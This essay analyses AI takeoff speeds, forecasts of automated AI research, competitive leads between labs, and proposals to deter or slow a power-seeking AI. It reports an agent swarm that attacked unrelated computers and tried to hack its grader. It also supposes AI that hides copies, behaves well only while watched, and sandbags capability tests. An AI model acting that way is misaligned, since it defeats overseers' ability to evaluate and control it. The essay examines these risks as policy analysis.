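In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will become good at improving AI gradually, rather than jumping from little use to excellent. He expected people to build a mediocre version first, then one that is almost excellent. Each would speed up research and earn money, so the world would already have been changing quickly for some time when the excellent version arrived.

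Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate.

The usual objection is that a modest difference between humans and other apes seems to have suddenly opened up a whole range of abilities. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could stay poor for a long time and then improve abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately look for useful abilities and pay for small gains in them. Events have supported Christiano on this narrow point, since companies have had AI that is moderately useful for AI research for a while, and it is still far from doing the whole job.

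Continuous progress can still be fast. An AI might pass through every level between mediocre and superb but spend only two weeks at each. If its developer kept the intermediate models private, the progress might also look like a sudden jump to outsiders.

Christiano's recent views show that knowing progress will be continuous tells us little about how fast it will be. In an interview published in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happened, the world economy would hardly have time for a four-year doubling first, unless it then took years to respond. The interview also discusses why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. The weaker versions have come first, as Christiano expected, but so far they have changed the companies'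 research much more than the world economy.

### What the forecasters are counting

Published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes when AI takes over AI research, when it has some effect in the physical world, and when human decisions no longer matter. Someone can expect the first to happen late and the others to follow within months, or the first to happen next year and the others to take decades.

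The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts the first. Its November 10 update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), says that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On this forecast, the later stages, at least up to the AI having the skills, could quite possibly take less than a year.

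Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress has doubled and AI deserves 80% of the credit, measured logarithmically, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They then used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
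| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Their full model, made to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's accounts of its own progress, and a mistake in those would move several rows at once. Davidson's model gives about a year to superintelligence, but only if the software feedback loop is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The February date moves later if the full model also has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

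Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. They conclude that AI is ahead of their model, but they couldn't settle on why the model was wrong. An observation that unlikely should also make us take other explanations more seriously, including nostalgebraist's proposal of a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. The group's dates have also moved a lot before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for fully automated coding later by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence.

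Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate its own research, because AI is already better at the work than he had realized and is improving faster. He thinks it only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. Mowshowitz also thinks the group has gone slightly too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

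Forecasters outside this circle have expected much less. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. By late 2026, METR estimated that progress at one company was already twice as fast, and would not have been surprised if it were three times as fast. Both forecasts now look low, although METR's estimate covers only one company and the survey only 18 people.

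The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked a larger panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. A single occupation that is hard to automate can delay this milestone for years, and an AI could take over AI research long before reaching it.

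The same panel's nearer forecasts are easier to check. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The best public models now succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 27 hours. If they succeed 80% of the time on tasks a sixth to a quarter as long, they have already reached between four and a half and seven hours at that success rate, and at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would pass eight hours by about March 2027.

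In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months away typically took six to 18. These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates for AI research earlier, but a weaker reason to move its dates for the later stages. The comparison mostly covered how fast models improve, and the 18 months included no example of an AI acquiring political skill or building an industry.

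Some of the disagreement is about the feedback loop. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because automated research would pack so much progress into a single year. Two weeks later Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this. Erdil doubts that AI could keep making far better use of a fixed pool of chips and real-world data over many factors of ten. He puts the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks there is a real chance that the software loop will do within three years what he otherwise expects to take more than a decade.

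## Whether rivals could keep up or intervene

Bostrom's last premise compares the AI with everyone who might stop it, so how fast it improves relative to them matters more than its absolute speed. An AI that became a thousand times as efficient in one month would gain nothing on a rival that did the same in that month, while one that took ten years could still come to dominate if everyone else stood still. Absolute speed matters mainly because it affects how much advantage a head start gives.

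### What a six-month head start is worth

Suppose two developers run the same feedback loop, and the second is six months behind the first. Each begins at the ordinary pace of one year of progress per year, and its pace then doubles every three months. After t years, the leader has made

progress = (2^(4t) − 1) / (4 ln 2)

years of ordinary progress. The second developer, still working at the ordinary pace, reaches the leader's starting point after six months. By then t is 0.5, and the leader has made 3/2.77, or about 1.08, years of progress. From there the second developer follows exactly the same path, always six months later. It falls further behind anyway, because the leader covers more ground in each six months than in the six before.

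Suppose instead that automation immediately makes each developer four times as fast, but the pace then halves every three months as good ideas run out. The leader again makes 1.08 years of progress in its first six months, but this time the gap closes.

| Months since the leader started | Gap if the pace keeps doubling | Gap if the pace keeps halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 1.08 years | 1.08 years |
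| 12 | 4.3 years | 0.27 years |
| 18 | 17 years | 0.07 years |

At six months, the second developer cannot tell from the size of the gap whether it will catch up. It would have to know whether the leader was speeding up or slowing down.

How a developer's lead over a rival changes depends on the returns to research, r. If both are on the same path, a lead measured in doublings of efficiency shrinks when r is below 1, stays the same when r is exactly 1, and grows when r is above 1. Even a shrinking lead could be enough for an AI that could use it within a few months.

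The table's middle column probably overstates how fast an advantage would grow for AI models that developers have to retrain. In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build a successor limits how fast a small advantage can grow. If each unit of improvement leads to 1.5 more by the next generation, the advantage grows at most 1.5-fold per generation. For the advantage to quadruple in six months, as in the table, developers would need to produce a new generation about every seven or eight weeks.

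### How far apart the developers are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a survey of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, found the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call. It put Chinese developers about eight months behind, more than the usual estimate of three to six months, because their models tended to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so eight months is also a rough estimate of the gap between the best closed and open-weight models.

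If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means a horizon 1.8 times as long, and an eight-month lead means one 4.7 times as long. When the leader's AI can do 27-hour tasks, the AI of a developer eight months behind can do tasks of about six hours. That is a large commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how it would let anyone take over the world.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that the loss curve Anthropic published in December includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November. The real gap between the two companies could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models.

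The lead has also passed from one company to another. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI took the lead when it began improving faster in 2024. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before that, so it overtook OpenAI once it sped up in the same way in late 2025. OpenAI's head start of about a year in the most important new training method did not produce a lasting lead. This is only weak evidence about automated research, because AI was doing little of the research when OpenAI pulled ahead.

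### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier job than a leader because it can learn from what the leader has already done. If useful ideas take a year to reach it, it can stay about a year behind without discovering much itself. The size of a lead, measured in progress, is then roughly

lead = leader's pace × time for ideas to spread

If progress became ten times faster, a one-year delay in ideas reaching rivals would give the leader a lead equal to ten years of progress at the ordinary pace, unless ideas also spread faster.

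Some ideas spread because developers publish them. Chinese companies still describe many of their advances in papers, though the leading American companies now seldom do. Other ideas spread when employees change jobs. A departing employee remembers which experiments failed, and that knowledge could save a competitor months of computing time. Both processes happen at a human pace. Even if AI made research ten times as fast, researchers couldn't change jobs ten times as often, although each would bring more knowledge to the new employer.

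A rival can catch up faster by stealing a model's weights. This closes the gap completely on the day of the theft, but the thief still needs chips to run many copies, and the weights don't include the research that went into them or the plans for the next model. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

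A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* suggests that Chinese developers rely a good deal on American models, both for training data and for guidance about which problems are worth attacking. It adds that Chinese progress might therefore slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. This kind of copying works only on models the rival can use, so it can't by itself close the gap with a model the leader keeps private.

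Rivals also have AI systems doing research, and the leader may be supplying some of them. A rival that can rent the leader's previous model has research labor only one release behind the leader's. According to the same survey, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch. Anthropic's product was thus helping to build a competitor's models.

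All of this assumes that the developer has the lead. If the AI itself wants power, its first opponents are inside the company and include the earlier models that staff use to monitor it, which may be only a few months behind it in capability. But theft would make matters worse in this case, because a stolen copy would presumably want the same things as the original. A rival that caught up by stealing the AI would give it a second place to operate from.

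Copies of one model would not necessarily keep each other in check either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

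### How leaders stay ahead

A leader can stop publishing and keep its best model for its own researchers. In the spring, only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. If the model made those engineers much faster, delaying its release gave them a head start that no rival could buy. The middle column of the table covers several months of such delays, with the pace rising throughout.

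However, a company that withholds its best model gives up some of the revenue that would have paid for chips, while selling that model equips its rivals. A company can earn some of the revenue and keep some of its advantage by selling an older model while using the new one internally, which is roughly what the leading companies do.

The leader can gain compute in other ways too. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI built a gigantic data center, couldn't make full use of it, and was handing it to Anthropic. But the same survey includes an estimate that OpenAI had twice as much future data center capacity under contract as Anthropic. The company with the best model may not have the most chips, which makes it harder for one company to extend its lead in every area. Chinese developers have a more serious shortage of compute because of American export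 controls.

A lead in chips may also matter less for training than people assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. 机器之心 notes that this surprised many in the industry. If training runs are that small, Anthropic's advantage probably lies largely in its methods, data and experiments. Methods are much easier to steal than a data center, so keeping the lead depends more on secrecy.

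### Bostrom, Hanson and Kokotajlo on a single winner

Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to leave one project in front, since rivals are ordinarily months behind and the whole takeoff could take less time than that. He also argued that an AI might use an advantage that a human government wouldn't. The United States, for instance, did not use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to take over the world. A government has officials who disagree, soldiers who may refuse, and voters who would be content with much less than the whole world. An AI might have none of these restraints. So an AI seeking power for itself could make do with a smaller lead than its developer would need, because it would be more willing to use it.

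The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single front-runner in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates the exchange to late 2008 and records a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local increase in capability, nicknamed "FOOM", that would leave an AI far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. According to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

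Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, which people copy, buy and combine. On that view, AI could make the whole economy grow extremely fast without any one part getting far ahead. In "Dreams of Autarky", an essay in the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, he criticized futurists for imagining systems that supply all their own needs, when nearly everything productive depends on trade.

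National economies fit Hanson's picture. Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, yet the richest country doesn't pull further and further ahead, because what its people learn soon spreads abroad. An AI project could keep its discoveries secret much more easily than a country can, because they are files on its own servers that it can use without showing them to anyone. It still has to buy chips and electricity, but it can do so without sharing its algorithms. Hanson's argument about trade is therefore stronger against an isolated AI that builds everything for itself than against a secretive company with a large budget.

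So far the industry fits neither Yudkowsky's picture nor Hanson's. Progress depends on a worldwide supply of chips, data and staff, as Hanson would expect, but only about five companies have been able to afford the most advanced models, and two of them were leading in the spring. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to score the debaters on predictions they made along the way. This is sensible because nobody has yet built the kind of system they mainly disagreed about.

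Kokotajlo (2019) takes a third position, between theirs. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that gradual progress spread over many projects does not rule out a single winner. It disputes the view that a single winner is impossible because some projects will always be only slightly behind the leader and coalitions will form to counterbalance it.

This reassurance may fail even under his definition of a soft takeoff, which is roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A six-month lead would then equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. An army of 1914 would have easily beaten an army of 1864, though an army only five years ahead might have struggled to win. A takeoff without sudden jumps could therefore still leave the runner-up helplessly behind.

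The comparison works only if leads last about as long in calendar time while everything else speeds up. If AI speeds up copying, spying and catching up by the same factor, a six-month lead shrinks to days or weeks and gives the leader no more advantage than six months did before. Some kinds of copying should speed up a lot. For example, AI engineers could take apart a competitor's product in an afternoon. But they couldn't start until the product was released, and a spy may still need a year to get a job with access to the competitor's secrets.

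Kokotajlo later became less confident in his original argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he said that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw, and he advised against including the essay in a collection of the year's best posts. His conclusion is still hard to dismiss, because a decisive lead requires the leader to produce new ideas faster than ideas spread, which can happen in a takeoff lasting years as well as one lasting hours.

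### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that can't keep up might still be able to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, go as far as bombing data centers. Since every state expects this, each should be deterred from seeking such dominance.

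Intervention by rivals is a serious challenge to Bostrom's last premise because rivals with enough warning could use missiles or hackers, even without good AI of their own.

Rivals would struggle to tell when to intervene. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. Suppose the rivals need six months to notice what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. In the example where the pace doubles every three months, the leader makes 1.08 years of progress in its first six months and 4.3 in the next six. Acting early prevents much more than acting late, but the evidence for acting is also much weaker early on. A government would have to attack a nuclear-armed country based on evidence such as an apparent increase in the rate of progress.

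Sabotage also destroys chips more easily than knowledge. If a company's main advantage is its algorithms, it can keep copies of them in many places and start again on other hardware. It would lose a lot of time, since experiments take far more computation than the final training run, but it might keep its lead.

A leader close to success may also be able to protect itself. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the proposal, says AI might provide drone swarms, decisive cyber weapons and new kinds of electromagnetic attack, among other things. Some of these could disable the rivals' means of sabotage. Rivals who knew this would have a reason to strike before the AI became dangerous, and the leader would have a reason to work quickly and in secret.

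Deterrence works on a decision-maker who has something to lose and can stop the project. A government facing an ultimatum can close a data center. But if the AI is pursuing power without the government's knowledge, the government may sincerely promise to stop and be unable to keep the promise. The commentary treats nominal control as control already lost. An AI with copies hidden elsewhere would also lose less from an attack on its developer, and might even benefit from one on a competitor. Sabotage could still help even if the threat of it deterred no one, because a foreign state that distrusted the AI might destroy it while the AI's developer still insisted that nothing was wrong.

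### Putting governments in charge

A government could take control of the developers in its own territory. It might order inspections, decide who may use a new model, or merge the leading companies into one national project.

If the United States merged its leading companies, it would be easier to slow down, because they would no longer be racing each other. The merger would also remove the leader's nearest rivals. The best American company is now a few months ahead of the next one, but the merged company's nearest competitor would be Chinese and, on the spring estimate, about eight months behind. Merging would also pool the companies' chips and discoveries, so it could create the single front-runner that competition has so far prevented.

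If the danger were an AI seeking power for itself, what the government did next would matter a great deal. Independent inspectors would make it harder for the AI to hide. But a government that took over a project for military reasons would probably connect the AI to weapons, intelligence and secure networks, which it would otherwise have had to obtain through the other skills Bostrom lists. Secrecy rules could also leave fewer outsiders to notice a problem.

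The measures so far are much milder. Several developers have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to setting shared safety standards, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Mowshowitz quotes. The White House has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Kokotajlo now wants governments to go much further. In "AI 2040", a policy plan he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding. Under the lead formula, this openness would also shrink any lead, because ideas would spread almost at once. That would make it harder for one country to dominate the other, but the openness would help both build dangerous systems unless they also agreed on limits.

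### Agreeing to go slower

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for "pacing the frontier". First, each developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

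*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's November essay, adds a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. After training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

Waiting before using each new model to build the next could slow progress considerably. Suppose each generation of models doubles the pace of research and takes 90 days to produce. After a year, the pace would be about 17 times what it was at the start. Adding a 14-day wait to each generation would reduce that to about 11 times, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about 4 times. Older models could keep working during the wait, but each new model couldn't immediately start on its successor, which is the step that makes the loop compound.

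A developer that waits alone gives up part of its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead, its six-week postponement gives up half of that. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the people who led its work on capabilities. These are real sacrifices and good evidence that Amodei's proposed speed limit is sincere. They are also small, which shows how little a company can give up on its own and is presumably why Amodei wants Congress to bind every developer. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

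In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he suggested slowing it down. A common slowdown could suit a leader, because if every developer's pace fell by half, the leader would still be ahead.

A fixed ceiling lets rivals catch up while the leader waits at it. Pachocki proposed something close to this in the post that published OpenAI's pretraining losses. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after people had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls from about 0.76, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, to between 0.68 and 0.70.

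The developers would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove most of this problem, though developers would need to keep that text out of their training data.

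A harder problem is that reinforcement learning hardly affects the loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures Kaplan used to make this point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

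Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. The last comes closest to measuring intelligence amplification, but it is also the hardest to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's doubling shows. Agreement among the companies may be as hard to get as good measurements. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to get every leading developer to agree.

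Pacing looks more promising than deterrence against a power-seeking AI, because it gives people time to examine each model before it helps design the next. An AI that wanted its successors to share its aims would have to pass this examination every time. But it might behave well for 14 days, or for 90, if it knew that people were watching, and it could deliberately do badly on capability tests to stay under a limit. Pretraining loss would probably be harder to fake, since developers can measure it before reinforcement learning teaches the model to pursue goals, although earlier AI models may be running the measurements. Kaplan's test of how well a model evades monitoring directly addresses this danger, but it would be least reliable for the models that evade monitoring best.
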